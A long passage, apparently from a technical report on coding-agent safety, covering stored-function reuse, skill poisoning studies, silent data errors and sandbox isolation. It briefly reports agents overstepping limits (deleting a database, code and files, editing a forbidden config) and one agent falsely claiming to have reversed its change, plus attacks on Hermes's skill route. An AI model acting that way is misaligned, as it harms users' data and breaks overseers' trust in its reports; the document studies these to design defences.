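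The rise from zero to 43% is not strong evidence against reuse, because Liu and colleagues count a case only if the agent reuses a stored function and the outcome is unsafe. An agent without stored functions can't meet the first condition, so its rate is zero by definition, even if it writes dangerous code in every task. For an informative comparison, the researchers would have to judge all second tasks by their outcomes, with and without a library. The definition may also explain some of the drop from 65.5% in 2025, so the figures don't show that newer models handle their functions more safely.

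*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did compare outcomes, but for skill files, which hold written instructions, rather than stored functions. An agent worked through alternating blocks of harmful and harmless tasks and saved skills as it went. The researchers then deleted everything except the skills and gave the agent three more harmless tasks. They tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for updating skills, all with the model MiniMax-M2.7.

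In all 21 combinations, agents saved unsafe skills. In 19, they retrieved one during the final tasks, and in 15 they did harm in those tasks. Agents without saved skills did almost no harm in the same tasks, so the skills caused the harm. But the researchers had selected final tasks that an agent could complete safely without saved skills, so the result can't show that reusing code is generally more dangerous than writing it fresh.

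The unsafe skills also came from malicious tasks, which fall outside a discussion of accidents. When Mao and colleagues replaced those tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the final tasks fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This suggests that ordinary work is less risky, but the test looked for specific harmful outcomes and could have missed a subtle weakness like the one in the tar function.

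### The arithmetic of reuse

These studies don't establish whether reusing a function does more harm than writing new code each time. A simple model shows how the two approaches differ. Let *q* be the chance that a newly written function is flawed, *t* the chance that the flaw does harm in any one use, and *n* the number of uses.

If the agent writes new code every time, each use does harm with probability *qt*, so the expected number of harmful uses is *nqt*. If it writes one function and reuses it, the function is flawed with probability *q*, and a flawed function does harm in *nt* uses on average, so the expected number is again *nqt*. With *q* = 0.05, *t* = 0.2 and *n* = 50, this is 50 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.5 harmful uses in either case.

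New code and a stored function distribute the harm differently. With new code, the chance of at least one harmful use is 1 − (1 − *qt*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, about 39%. With one stored function, it is *q*(1 − (1 − *t*)<sup>*n*</sup>). This is close to *q*, about 5%, because a flawed function is almost certain to do harm at some point in 50 uses.

| | New code each time | One stored function |
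| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harmful uses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one harmful use | 39% | 5% |
| Average number of harmful uses, if there are any | 1.3 | 10 |

If 100 companies each use an agent for the same 50 tasks, and the agents write new code every time, about 39 companies have an accident, most of them only one. If each agent instead saves and reuses a single function, about five companies have accidents, with around ten each. The total number of accidents is the same, but the other 95 companies see no harm and may conclude that their libraries are safe.

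### Where the simple model breaks down

The model holds *t* constant, but an agent may reuse a function in a task where its flaw is more likely to cause harm. `sync_directories` was harmless in the test folder, where the user wanted the extra files deleted, but would have been destructive in the live one. A function that removes personal details from customer records may remove too few from medical records. If reuse in new settings raises *t* from 0.2 to 0.6, while code written for each setting would have kept it at 0.2, the expected number of harmful uses is 1.5, three times as many as with new code.

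The model also treats each new piece of code as an independent attempt, but a language model given the same request may repeat a mistake, as models often did with invented package names. If it leaves out the same check every time, writing new code spreads the flaw just as a stored function would, and each copy has to be repaired separately.

Stored functions can also call one another, as they do in Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. If 20 stored functions use the same small function to read dates, and it confuses days and months, all 20 can go wrong, even if the agent never calls the small function directly. If a function depends on nine others, and each of the ten has an independent 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%.

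As a library grows, it becomes more likely to contain a flawed function. If each function independently has a 5% chance of being flawed, a library of 100 has five flawed functions on average and less than a 1% chance of having none. A larger library also tends to have more similar functions for the search to choose from. If an agent repairs `extract_tar_contents` by saving a second version under a new name, both versions match a request to extract an archive, and the search may return the old one.

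A flaw that enters the library early can affect more tasks. Mao and colleagues varied when the malicious tasks occurred in two of their combinations. When these tasks came first, 40.7% of the harmless learning tasks had a harmful result, compared with 19.8% when they came last. The rate of harm in the final tasks was similar, because the unsafe skills were in the library by then in both cases.

### The case for reuse

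The simple model also leaves out repair, which is the best argument for keeping functions. Correcting a flaw in a stored function removes it from every later use, but if someone corrects a one-off script, the next script may still have the same flaw.

In the example above, a flawed function that nobody repairs does harm ten times. If people notice the first harmful use and repair the function at once, it does harm only once, and the expected number of harmful uses falls from 0.5 to 0.05. If they notice only one harmful use in four, a flawed function does harm about 3.7 times on average within the 50 uses, and the expected number is about 0.18, still well below the figure for new code. This advantage disappears if nobody notices the harm.

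Reuse also makes careful review more worthwhile. Few people would spend an hour checking a script that runs once, but if a function runs 50 times, an hour of checking works out to about a minute per use. Programmers have relied on this for decades by using well-tested packages for encryption or dates instead of writing their own code. An agent's private function offers the same benefit only if someone tests it, and it may have only one user to notice a fault, while a popular package has thousands who may report one.

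### Checks before storage

An agent's program can check each new function before adding it to the library. Shao and colleagues recommend static analysis, which searches code for known weaknesses without running it. This could detect the unguarded `extractall` in the tar function, but it would not flag `sync_directories`, because deleting the extra files was part of the task.

Yang, Liu and colleagues' *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) gives some of the most direct evidence for checking early. Their system writes small programs that examine an agent's planned actions and block unsafe ones. It stores these programs, merges new ones with similar old ones and reuses them, on average in more than half of the cases. More than 20% of the new safety programs that DeepSeek or GPT-4o wrote contained weaknesses.

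A separate auditing agent then reviewed the programs, and the system repaired those that failed. The share of programs with weaknesses fell from 44.78% to 8.20% for programming tasks with DeepSeek, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for financial tasks with GPT-4o. In the arithmetic above, expected harm is proportional to *q*, so the first reduction would prevent about 80% of it. But about one program in 12 would still enter the library with a weakness. A language model also counted the weaknesses, so any that both it and the auditor tend to overlook would not appear in these figures.

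A scanner also has to cover the route by which an agent adds its own functions to the library. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent that writes and updates its own skills. Its security scanner blocked only one of them on that route. The attacks were deliberate, so the rate doesn't apply to accidental flaws, but a scanner can't find either kind of flaw in a function it never examines.

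### Checks at reuse

For functions that are sound but unsuitable, the check has to come just before the agent uses them. Shao and colleagues propose that a second language model judge each function again in its new setting, but did not test this. Before the second call to `sync_directories`, such a judge would need to identify which files the function would delete and take into account that the user had mentioned only one file. The function's code alone doesn't show which files it would delete, so the judge would also need a list of what was in the live folder.

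Rechecking a stored function before every call would use up some of the time and money that reuse saves. A program could recheck it only when the setting changes, such as when the function is used with a different account, with a new type of data or on a live system for the first time. The program can detect some of these changes by comparing the new call with a record of earlier ones.

A general warning takes less effort but is less reliable. Liu and colleagues reminded ten models that both stored functions and downloaded code might be unsafe. On average, unsafe reuse of the models' own functions fell from 43% to 35%. It fell for seven models, stayed the same for two and rose for one. The warning had a much larger effect on how some models handled downloaded code that contained hidden malware. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance of such code fell from 86% of cases to 3%, but its rate of unsafe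 reuse stayed at 40%. The warning may have helped less with flawed functions because they look like ordinary code, whereas malware contains something that plainly doesn't belong there.

Mao and colleagues tested a system called SafeEvolve, which checks skills both when the agent saves them and when it uses them. When the agent saves a skill, one model looks for unsafe steps and another may delete or narrow them but not add any text. When the agent uses skills, the search ranks them by how useful and how risky they have been. A harmful result counts against every skill the agent had loaded, and SafeEvolve removes a skill after enough of these results.

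The researchers ran SafeEvolve with two methods of updating skills, on a total of 150 final tasks. Harmful outcomes fell from 32 to 6, but completed tasks also fell, from 80 to 61. A variant that tested repaired skills on harmless tasks before accepting them had 8 harmful outcomes and 78 completed tasks. SecureClaw, a rule-based product from Adversa AI, had 7 harmful outcomes and 90 completed tasks. SafeEvolve had a clearer advantage over SecureClaw in keeping agents from loading unsafe skills, which may do harm in one task even if they do none in another. Agents loaded unsafe skills in only 8.7% of the final tasks under SafeEvolve, compared with 24.7% under SecureClaw.

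SafeEvolve relies on its records of past results, whereas Shao and colleagues propose a fresh judgment. A function with 50 good results in test folders would therefore rank high just before its first run on a live system.

### Version records

When somebody finds a flaw in a stored function, they need to know which earlier tasks it affected. If the agent has overwritten the old function, they can't tell whether an earlier task ran the flawed version or the repaired one.

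The program should keep every version of a function and record where the function came from, what it was meant for, which other functions call it and which version each task used. Shao and colleagues recommend a log that nobody can alter, labels for versions known to be safe and a tested way of returning to one. Version-control software such as Git can do much of this. But *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* treats records of origin and the ability to withdraw an item as requirements, and cautions that existing systems do not necessarily enforce them.

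The record of a function's purpose may be the most useful part of its entry. If the entry for `sync_directories` included "makes two folders identical, deletes extra files, tested only on test folders", a program could block the function from running on a live folder until someone had reviewed it. The description that the search uses might mention only the copying and omit the deletion.

Restoring an earlier version of a function can cause new errors. Suppose a function that adds up expenses reads amounts through a second function. Someone changes the second function to return cents instead of euros, then updates the first to convert cents back to euros. If they later restore only the old version of the second function, the totals will be too small by a factor of 100. The two functions have to be restored together, so the record needs to include the calls between them.

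### Expiry

An expiry date limits how long a flawed function can remain in use. Suppose each function expires after ten uses and the agent writes a replacement. Over 50 uses, the agent writes five functions instead of one. A flawed function does harm about twice instead of ten times, but the agent has five chances to introduce a flaw. The expected number of harmful uses is still 0.5, and the chance of at least one harmful use rises from 5% to about 20%.

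Automatic replacement therefore spreads the harm out without reducing it. It can also replace a function that has worked well for months with an untested one. Expiry helps more if it leads to a check, such as making the agent test the function against current data before using it again. A company might set shorter expiry periods for functions that delete files or send payments than for those that only read data.

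Expiry can also depend on results, as in SafeEvolve. When Mao and colleagues switched off the removal of unsafe skills, agents loaded such skills in 17.3% of the final tasks instead of 8.7%. But they also completed more of the tasks, 60.7% instead of 40.7%, because some of the skills that would have been removed were useful. This approach depends on someone or something detecting the harm, so it would not remove a function whose wrong answers go unnoticed.

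### Recall

To recall a flawed function, its owner withdraws it everywhere and finds the work it has already affected. If `extract_tar_contents` turns out to be unsafe, its owner would first block it, so that searches no longer return it and existing calls stop with an error. They would then find the functions that depend on it and the copies in other projects, and list the tasks that ran the flawed version. In some of those tasks, extracting an archive may have written files where it shouldn't have.

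Blocking a flawed function can interrupt useful work. If 20 other functions depend on it, all of them may stop until someone repairs it. The alternative is to let them keep running with a known flaw. A warning may be enough for a function that only produces slightly inaccurate charts, but one that deletes live files should be blocked at once.

Copies are harder to fix, as with the skill file that spread the name `react-codeshift`. A library can avoid this problem by keeping one shared version that each project references, but then a bad update reaches every project at once. The owner can reduce that risk by testing the update in one project first.

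Withdrawing a function also can't undo what it has already done. If `sync_directories` had run on the live folder, withdrawing it would prevent the next deletion, but someone would still have to restore the missing configuration files from a backup.

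## Stored functions that return wrong results without an error

A silent error is a wrong result that comes without an exception (an error that stops a Python program unless the code handles it) or a warning. Somebody may notice missing files if a function deletes the wrong ones, but if a stored function returns a wrong number, the agent may use it in the next step or put it in a report without anyone noticing. A clean rerun reveals a silent error caused by hidden state in a notebook, but a stored function that doesn't suit its new data gives the same wrong answer on every run.

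### Assumptions that hold for the first task

A function's code relies on assumptions about the data that are often undocumented. They may all hold for the first task but not for a later one.

| What the function assumes | What the new data contains | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distances are in kilometers | Distances in miles | Mileage payments are 38% too low |
| Times are local to the shop | Times from a New York shop in UTC, the international reference time | A sale at 9 p.m. on March 31 counts toward April |
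| A blank means zero | Blanks where nobody took a reading | The average of 20, a blank and 22 comes out as 14 instead of 21 |
| The amount is in the third column | A new tax column in third place | The total adds up the tax |

Python raises no error in any of these cases, because every value is a valid number or time. If a function looks up a column by name and the column has a different name in the new file, Python usually raises an error. It doesn't if the column keeps its name but changes its meaning, as when "amount" starts to include tax.

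A function's description can also be broader than its code. In Shao and colleagues' experiments on reused functions, the instructions told the agent to store a function only if it served a general purpose. Each entry had to list a description, the type of each input, the output and any required packages, but the template had no field for units or for the kind of data the function had worked on. The sample function in the instructions calculates the area of a rectangle and rejects negative lengths, but it accepts a length in feet and a width in meters.

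### A date function that misreads 132 days

Suppose an American office exports its expenses with dates such as 03/14/2026, and an agent stores this function to find the month of each one:

```python
from dateutil import parser

def month_of(text):
    return parser.parse(text).month
```

dateutil is a widely used Python package for handling dates. Its documentation page, dateutil's *parser*, explains that it returns a date "even for dates which are ambiguous" and by default takes the first number as the month. In the source code of dateutil, a first number above 12 becomes the day instead, and the package gives no warning that it has changed the order.

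The function reads every date in the American file correctly. Then the London office sends a file with the day first.

| Date in the London file | Intended date | Date the function reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14/03/2026 | March 14 | March 14 |
| 05/03/2026 | March 5 | May 3 |
| 03/03/2026 | March 3 | March 3 |

The first 12 days of each month have numbers that could also be months, which makes 144 ambiguous dates in a year. In 12 of them, the day and month are the same number, so swapping them changes nothing. The function misreads the other 132, or 36% of the dates in a 365-day year.

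The monthly figures may still look normal. If the London office recorded one expense a day, the function would wrongly move 11 March expenses to other months and 11 expenses from other months into March. The March count would still be correct at 31, as would the total for the year.

An agent that discovers the fault might turn on `dayfirst`, which makes dateutil try the day first. This is also a preference, and dateutil switches the order if the result would not be a valid date. The setting therefore fixes the London file but breaks others.

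| Format of the file | Dates misread in a year, default setting | Dates misread in a year, `dayfirst=True` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Month first (03/14/2026) | 0 | 132 |
| Day first (14/03/2026) | 132 | 0 |
| Year first (2026-03-14) | 0 | 132 |

In the last row, dateutil reads 2026-03-05 as May 3 because `dayfirst` is on. This is the most surprising result, since people use year-first dates partly to avoid confusing the day with the month.

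dateutil also fills in whatever a date leaves out. Given "March 2026", it takes the day of the month from the computer's clock, so the same file can produce different results on different days. If a time has no time zone, dateutil returns it without one, and a later step may assume the wrong zone.

### Why the original tests pass

`month_of` would pass a test for every day of the year if all the dates came from the American office. Tests usually come from the task the function was written for, as they did in LATM, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal a problem with a different kind of data. If the same model writes both the function and its tests, it may make the same assumption in both.

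Looking at the new file may not reveal the error. If the agent reads only the first row of the London file and finds 14/03/2026, it sees a date that the function handles correctly. Comparing five random rows with the original receipts works better, since the chance that all five are right is only about 11%. The receipts are necessary because an American colleague who sees "05/03/2026" next to "May 3" will probably find nothing wrong.

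### Age and postal code left in medical records

One of the five cases that Shao and colleagues wrote by hand shows the same problem with personal data. A user asked an agent running on GPT-4.1 to remove the main personal identifiers from a customer database, which had "name" and "phone" columns. The agent stored a function, `identify_pii_columns`, that searched for columns matching a fixed list of keywords. The function's name refers to personally identifiable information (PII), a category far broader than the list.

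The second task involved medical records with names, phone numbers, postal codes, ages, genders, appointment times and medication. The user was in a hurry to give the data to a commercial team. The agent reused its function, which left age and postal code in place. Together, these can identify a patient. If a village has only one 91-year-old, anyone who knows her could find her row and read the rest of it.

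The agent's plan for the medical records included steps to validate the result and export a compliance log. If the validation used the same keyword list, it could confirm only that the listed columns were gone. The log would then have falsely indicated to the commercial team that the records were anonymous.

This single constructed example does not show how often such errors happen, and the user's request encouraged reuse by asking the agent to build on its existing capabilities. The larger experiments by Shao and colleagues, and the 2026 version by Liu and colleagues, tested for security weaknesses, so an agent that reused a function and reported a wrong total would have counted as safe. The CREATOR experiments did count wrong answers, but the agent wrote new code for each question.

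Researchers could measure silent errors from reuse by giving agents functions that are correct for one kind of data, then setting tasks that use another kind and have known answers. They would need to count correct answers, reported errors and silent errors separately, and compare these counts with those for agents that start with an empty library.

### Ariane 5: code outside its tested range

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that was almost the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

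The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Part of the software aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly if it stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the engineers kept it, apparently because they did not want to change software that worked.

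Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. The software failed when a value related to that speed became too large to convert to an integer. The engineers had found seven variables that could cause such a failure and protected four of them. They left this one unprotected because they believed it either could not become too large or had a wide safety margin, and because they wanted to limit the computer's workload. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, and nobody had tested the system with it. When investigators ran the software with the trajectory from the flight, it failed in the same way.

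Like Ariane's software, `month_of` worked perfectly on the data it was written for. But `month_of` keeps running when given unfamiliar dates, whereas Ariane's software detected the error and shut down the computer it ran on, as its specification required. The main computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data, without raising an error, and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

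The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimates, because a rocket in flight can't wait for someone to fix its software. A stored function that handles expense reports should usually stop when its input is ambiguous, because someone can resolve the ambiguity before the report is processed. The dateutil library always returns its best guess, so it is a poor fit for accounts.

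### Mars Climate Orbiter: numbers in the wrong unit

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on September 23, 1999. The Mishap Investigation Board's *Phase I Report* (1999) separates the root cause from the contributing causes. According to the finding that Huggins quotes in *metric conversion* (2000), the root cause was that "Small Forces", a ground software file used to model the spacecraft's path, contained thruster data in English units instead of metric units.

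Reading pounds of force as newtons underestimates the force by a factor of about 4.45. The result was still a valid number, so the software kept calculating. The Mars Climate Orbiter came about 170 kilometers too close to Mars, and NASA (2009) believes the atmosphere destroyed it.

The navigation team had a warning in the week before arrival, when they thought the spacecraft might pass Mars at an altitude of only 150 to 170 kilometers instead of the planned 226, according to *Mars orbiter failure*. Edward Stone, director of JPL, which ran the mission, acknowledged in the laboratory's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* that his staff had failed to recognize and correct a simple error. NASA's statement, published by SpaceNews, lists eight contributing factors, including the lack of a complete end-to-end check of the navigation software.

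This error was silent, as an agent's can be, but it arose because two teams on the same mission used different units, not because a correct function was reused on a new task. The navigators also had a planned altitude to compare with their estimates, and the loss of the spacecraft made the error obvious. A user who asks an agent for a monthly total often has no expected figure and may never find out that the total was wrong.

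### Input conditions

An input condition is something that must be true of the data for the function to work, such as that dates are written month first or distances are in kilometers. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the inertial system's specification did not state its operating limits. The board thought such a statement should be mandatory for critical equipment and would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

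A written condition helps only if someone reads it and acts on it. "Small Forces" was supposed to use metric units, but the software still accepted English ones. It is safer for the function to check the condition itself:

```python
from datetime import datetime

def month_of(text):
    return datetime.strptime(text, "%m/%d/%Y").month
```

This version accepts only dates with the month first, so it stops with an error at 14/03/2026. pandas, a Python package for working with tables, changed in a similar way. Gorelli (2022) pointed out in *PDEP-4* that pandas read 12-01-2000 as December 1 but 13-01-2000 as January 13. The pandas developers adopted his proposal to infer the format from the first date and apply it to all the others, so that a date that doesn't fit causes an error. Users can still ask for a separate guess for each date, which the pandas documentation calls "risky".

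A strict format still misses some files. If a London file contains five dates chosen at random from the year, there is about a 1% chance that all five fall in the first 12 days of a month and raise no error. Real dates are often less random. A London file of rent payments on the first of each month runs from 01/01/2026 to 01/12/2026, and the strict function reads these as the first 12 days of January. The file does not show which date order is correct, so the user or the system that produced the file has to specify it.

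`identify_pii_columns` removes the columns on its list and keeps everything else. For personal data, it would be safer to keep only approved columns and stop at any other. A function with that rule would have stopped at "age" and "postal code". Somebody would then have to decide whether to keep each new column, which takes time, but that decision is the hard part of making medical records anonymous.

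Input conditions cover only the assumptions that someone has noticed. Ariane's engineers knew that the variable could cause a failure, but misjudged how large it could become. When an agent stores a function, it could at least record the unit, date order, time zone and meaning of blanks, since these assumptions are common and easy to state.

### Checks on plausible ranges

A range check tests whether a result is possible. For example, an expense report should not contain future dates. If the London office has one expense a day and sends its January to September expenses on September 30, the original `month_of` misreads 99 dates and puts 27 of them in October, November or December. A check for future months would catch the error immediately.

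The same check would find nothing in a file covering all of last year. Every date would be valid and in the past, and if the file had one expense a day, each month would have the right number of entries. A range check is therefore most useful when it uses a known fact about the file, such as that it covers only March.

Range checks also catch large errors more easily than small ones. A total that is 100 times too large is obvious, but a mileage payment that is 38% too low could pass for a correct payment to someone who drove less that month. Limits tight enough to catch it will also flag many correct payments, and people may start to ignore the warnings.

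### A second calculation

A second calculation helps only if it doesn't contain the same mistake. Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software, an arrangement that protects against a broken part but not against a design error. The backup failed first, and the active system failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later.

Asking the same model to write a second function has the same weakness, because the model may make the same assumption again. Two functions that look different can still depend on the same package. Before Gorelli's change, pandas used dateutil to read each date, so a second function written with pandas could have matched `month_of` on all 132 wrong dates.

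A calculation from different data is more independent. The office could compare its monthly totals with its bank statements, which do not depend on how the agent reads dates. They will rarely match exactly, because banks may record payments a few days late, but 11 misplaced expenses a month would probably show. Rechecks like this are most worthwhile the first time a function runs on data from a new source, and when its results will be used to pay someone or release private records.

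### A record for each result

The version records described earlier can show which tasks ran a faulty function. Correcting a silent error also means finding each wrong result, so every result needs its own record of the function, version, input file and settings that produced it.

The record should also include the versions of any packages the function uses, since a package update can change the function's behavior without changing its text. For example, a function that calls pandas could silently mix two date orders in a file before Gorelli's change, but stop with an error on the same file afterward.

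Suppose someone discovers the London error after the agent has produced 40 reports. If the records show that only six used `month_of` on London files, someone can correct those six. Without records, all 40 are in doubt. The records also have to track where each result is used later, because the annual budget may use a wrong monthly total without calling `month_of`. If somebody copies the total into a slide by hand, the records won't link the slide to the error.

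## Isolating the code that agents run

Checking a function's inputs and results makes a mistake less likely to do harm, while isolation limits how much damage a mistake can do. Khoo and colleagues sort their controls for agents in the same way, into those that reduce the likelihood of a failure and those that reduce its impact. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that better models and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of a failure, but that the possible damage keeps growing as agents get more access.

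### What each layer shares with the computer

Every operating system has a kernel, the part that controls the disk, the memory and the network. To open a file, a program must make a system call, a request to the kernel, which either opens the file or returns an error. The four common layers of isolation differ in what the code can request and in whether it uses the kernel of the host, the computer everything runs on.

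The lightest layer limits a single process. The harness uses the operating system to start a command with reduced permissions, which also apply to every program the command starts. Coding agents mostly use Seatbelt for this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The command still works with the user's real files and installed programs, but the kernel blocks it from writing outside certain folders. These restrictions add little delay.

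The kernel applies its limits after the shell has expanded a command, unlike a filter that searches the command's text. If the developer whose `rm -rf` command ended in `~/` had limited the agent's writes to the project folder, the kernel would have stopped the command from deleting the photographs elsewhere in the home directory. The command could still have deleted the whole project if the project was in the home directory. A link to another folder doesn't get around the limit because, as Anthropic notes, Seatbelt checks the resolved path, which is where the link finally leads.

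The limits a sandbox places on a process may not cover memory or processor time. Bike4Mind's *CLI Sandbox*, the documentation for a lesser-known command-line agent, lists both as unrestricted.

A container gives the code its own set of files and processes. The code can access an image, which is a prepared copy of a small Linux system, and any host folders that someone has mounted, or made available inside the container. It can't read or delete the home directory unless someone mounts it. The code still makes its system calls to the host's kernel. A container usually starts within about a second once the image is on the machine, but someone has to build an image with the tools the project needs. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, explains that Cursor's developers decided against containers on the Mac because containers would have limited the agent to Linux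 programs.

gVisor adds a second kernel between a container and the host. According to Gemini CLI's documentation, it intercepts all of the container's system calls and handles them in its own kernel, which is an ordinary program written in the language Go. The extra step takes time, so programs that open thousands of small files slow down the most, and those that depend on unusual kernel features may not run. gVisor works only on Linux. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic uses it for Claude.ai, its chat service.

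A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, so the code shares the host's hardware but not its operating system. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, keeps these machines small by leaving out most of the devices a full virtual machine imitates. Amazon's specification for Firecracker allows 125 milliseconds to start a minimal Linux system and about 5 megabytes of extra memory for each machine. Those figures don't include the memory the code needs or the time to load a project's tools. Haugland writes that virtual machines on the Mac would have meant "unacceptable startup latency and memory overhead", but gives no measurements.

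Docker (2026) released small virtual machines for coding agents on macOS and Windows. An agent can install packages or delete files in one of them without changing the host. However, it can't use the user's personal settings, because Docker makes only the project's configuration available inside the virtual machine.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends running agent-generated code on isolated machines, such as virtual machines, with a separate one for each user or job that must not share data. For accidents, though, the choice of isolation layer often matters less than what the code is allowed to access. If someone has mounted the whole home directory as a writable folder, a faulty clean-up script can delete it from inside a container or a virtual machine as easily as on the host. The stronger layers are most useful when an agent installs a harmful package by mistake, since that code may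 attack the kernel. Any of these layers can fail because of a flaw in its software or a mistake in its settings.

### Controls inside the boundary

Suppose `expenses.csv` is in a folder called `data`, and the agent has written a script, `total.py`, in a copy of the user's project. This command runs the script in a container with limits on files, network access, memory, processor use and time:

```
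docker run --rm --network none --memory 1g --cpus 1 \
  --mount type=bind,src="$PWD/data",dst=/data,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src="$PWD/copy",dst=/work \
  python:3.13 timeout 60 python /work/total.py
```

The script can read the expense file but not change it, and it can write to the copy of the project. It has no network connection and can use at most one gigabyte of memory and one processor, for at most 60 seconds. Docker deletes the container when the script ends, so only the changes in `copy` remain.

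#### Read-only mounts

A read-only mount suits data that a task needs to read but not change. If the tests in the junction accident of September 2026 had run in a container with the live files mounted read-only, the tests could still have read those files, but the script could not have deleted them.

A read-only mount can also enforce an instruction. In the Cloudflare incident described earlier, the developer had told the agent to add new code without changing anything that already existed. Al Hasan and Biswas report that the agent changed a configuration file, `wrangler.toml`, anyway, after which the system would not start. The agent then falsely claimed to have reversed the change. If that file had been mounted read-only, the first edit would have failed. This only works if someone knows in advance which files the task should leave alone, and many repairs require changes to configuration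 files.

#### A disposable copy of the workspace

An agent that works on a copy can't damage the original until somebody transfers the changes. If the agent that deleted 3,421 lines of working code during the eight-hour session had been working on a copy, the developer could have compared it with the original and thrown it away. Build servers start each job on a fresh machine for similar reasons.

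An agent's copy of a project has to contain real files, since links would lead back to the originals. Programmers often use a Git worktree, a second set of a project's files that takes little space because it shares the project's history with the first. According to Anthropic, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write to the shared history because otherwise the agent could not save its commits. An agent in a worktree can therefore damage the record of earlier versions even if it leaves the original files intact.

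Copies are also less convenient for very large projects and for projects that depend on something outside the folder, such as a local database. If the copy connects to the same database as the original, the agent can delete live data without changing any original file.

#### Network access through an approved list

The operating system restricts network access by blocking all of the code's direct connections except those to a program called a proxy. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the proxy runs outside the sandbox, checks each requested site against a list, and asks the user about new ones. The limit also applies to any script or program that the agent's command starts.

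The operating system has to enforce a sandbox's network restrictions, as OpenAI learned when it built one for Codex on Windows. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes a first version that set the standard proxy settings to an address where nothing was listening. Many programs obeyed those settings and failed to connect, but even harmless programs could ignore them and go online. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account and uses the Windows firewall to block that account's connections.

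An approved list controls which sites the code can contact, but usually not what it does there. If the list includes github.com, a script that can download a library may also be able to upload private files. Anthropic warns that such broad entries can let data out. If a team approves a package registry, an agent can invent a package name and install whatever is registered under it. An approved list without Railway would have stopped PocketOS's agent from deleting the database, but a team that hosts its systems at Railway might well have approved it.

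According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex has a setup phase that can go online to install the packages the project specifies. Before the agent starts, OpenAI removes the secrets that setup needed. The agent then works offline unless the user has allowed internet access. While offline, it can't install a package under an invented name, as with Code Interpreter.

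#### Memory, processor and time

A limit on memory or processor use keeps a faulty loop from freezing the user's computer, and a time limit stops a script that would otherwise run forever. These limits protect much less against deletion. The script in the junction accident deleted roughly 540 files a second, so a 60-second limit would still have let it delete about 32,000.

Stopping a script can also leave its work half finished. If the script was renaming a thousand files, the user may find 600 new names and 400 old ones, and a second run may not handle this mixture correctly. Running the script on a disposable copy of the files makes a time limit safer, because the user can discard the unfinished result.

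### How coding agents are isolated by default

The developers' documentation from 2026 describes very different starting points. In the table, "project" means the folder in which the user started the agent.

| Agent | Isolated by default? | Where commands can write | Network access for commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex on the user's computer | Yes | Project and temporary folders, except the project's `.git` | None |
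| Codex in the cloud | Yes, in a container | Inside the container | None after setup |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | No | If the user turns the sandbox on: project and a temporary folder | If the user turns the sandbox on: new sites need approval |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Yes, in a virtual machine | Inside the virtual machine | Sites on a default list |
| Zed | Yes | Project, except `.git` | None |

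Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, introduced in version 2.0 of its editor, runs commands automatically in a sandbox without network access. Haugland reported in February 2026 that a third of requests on supported systems ran with the sandbox. Gemini CLI users have to turn on isolation with a flag or a setting. To use gVisor, they also have to install it and select it by name.

#### Files that sandboxed code can read

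A sandbox on the user's own computer usually restricts writing much more than reading. Wiesen says that Codex can read files almost anywhere by default. Claude Code's sandbox also lets commands read the whole computer except certain folders, and it has no built-in list of credential files to block. An agent that searches for a key, as in issue 9637, could still find one. The network limits might stop a script from sending the key to an unapproved site, but they would not stop the key from reaching the company that runs the model.

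Users can block access to particular files and environment variables. Claude Code can also give commands a placeholder and have the proxy insert the real key, which makes the proxy a simple credential broker. Someone has to list each credential first, and any forgotten copies stay readable.

#### Tools and commands outside Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, not its file-editing tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points in a session). So if the permission rules allow it, the agent can use its editing tool to change a file that the sandbox stops shell commands from changing. For unattended work, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program.

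The sandbox can also be absent when the user expects it. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without isolation. On Windows the sandbox works only inside WSL2, so people who use Claude Code directly on Windows don't have it.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may try to run it again outside. The retry normally needs the user's approval, but an existing rule can grant it. For example, a user who has allowed all `curl` commands, to avoid being asked about downloads, has also allowed them to run outside the sandbox. One setting turns off these retries, and another prevents Claude Code from starting if the sandbox is unavailable. A company can enforce both settings for its developers.

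#### Protection of a project's history

Codex and Zed both stop commands from writing to `.git`. This protects the project's history, so a developer who loses files can restore any version saved there. The developer in the junction accident lost the history along with the files. Claude Code's sandbox protects only the configuration and hooks in `.git`, so a faulty command could still delete the saved versions.

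Codex must ask permission before committing, because commits write to `.git`. For folders without version control, OpenAI recommends starting in read-only mode, because they have no history to restore from.

#### Settings that remove the limits

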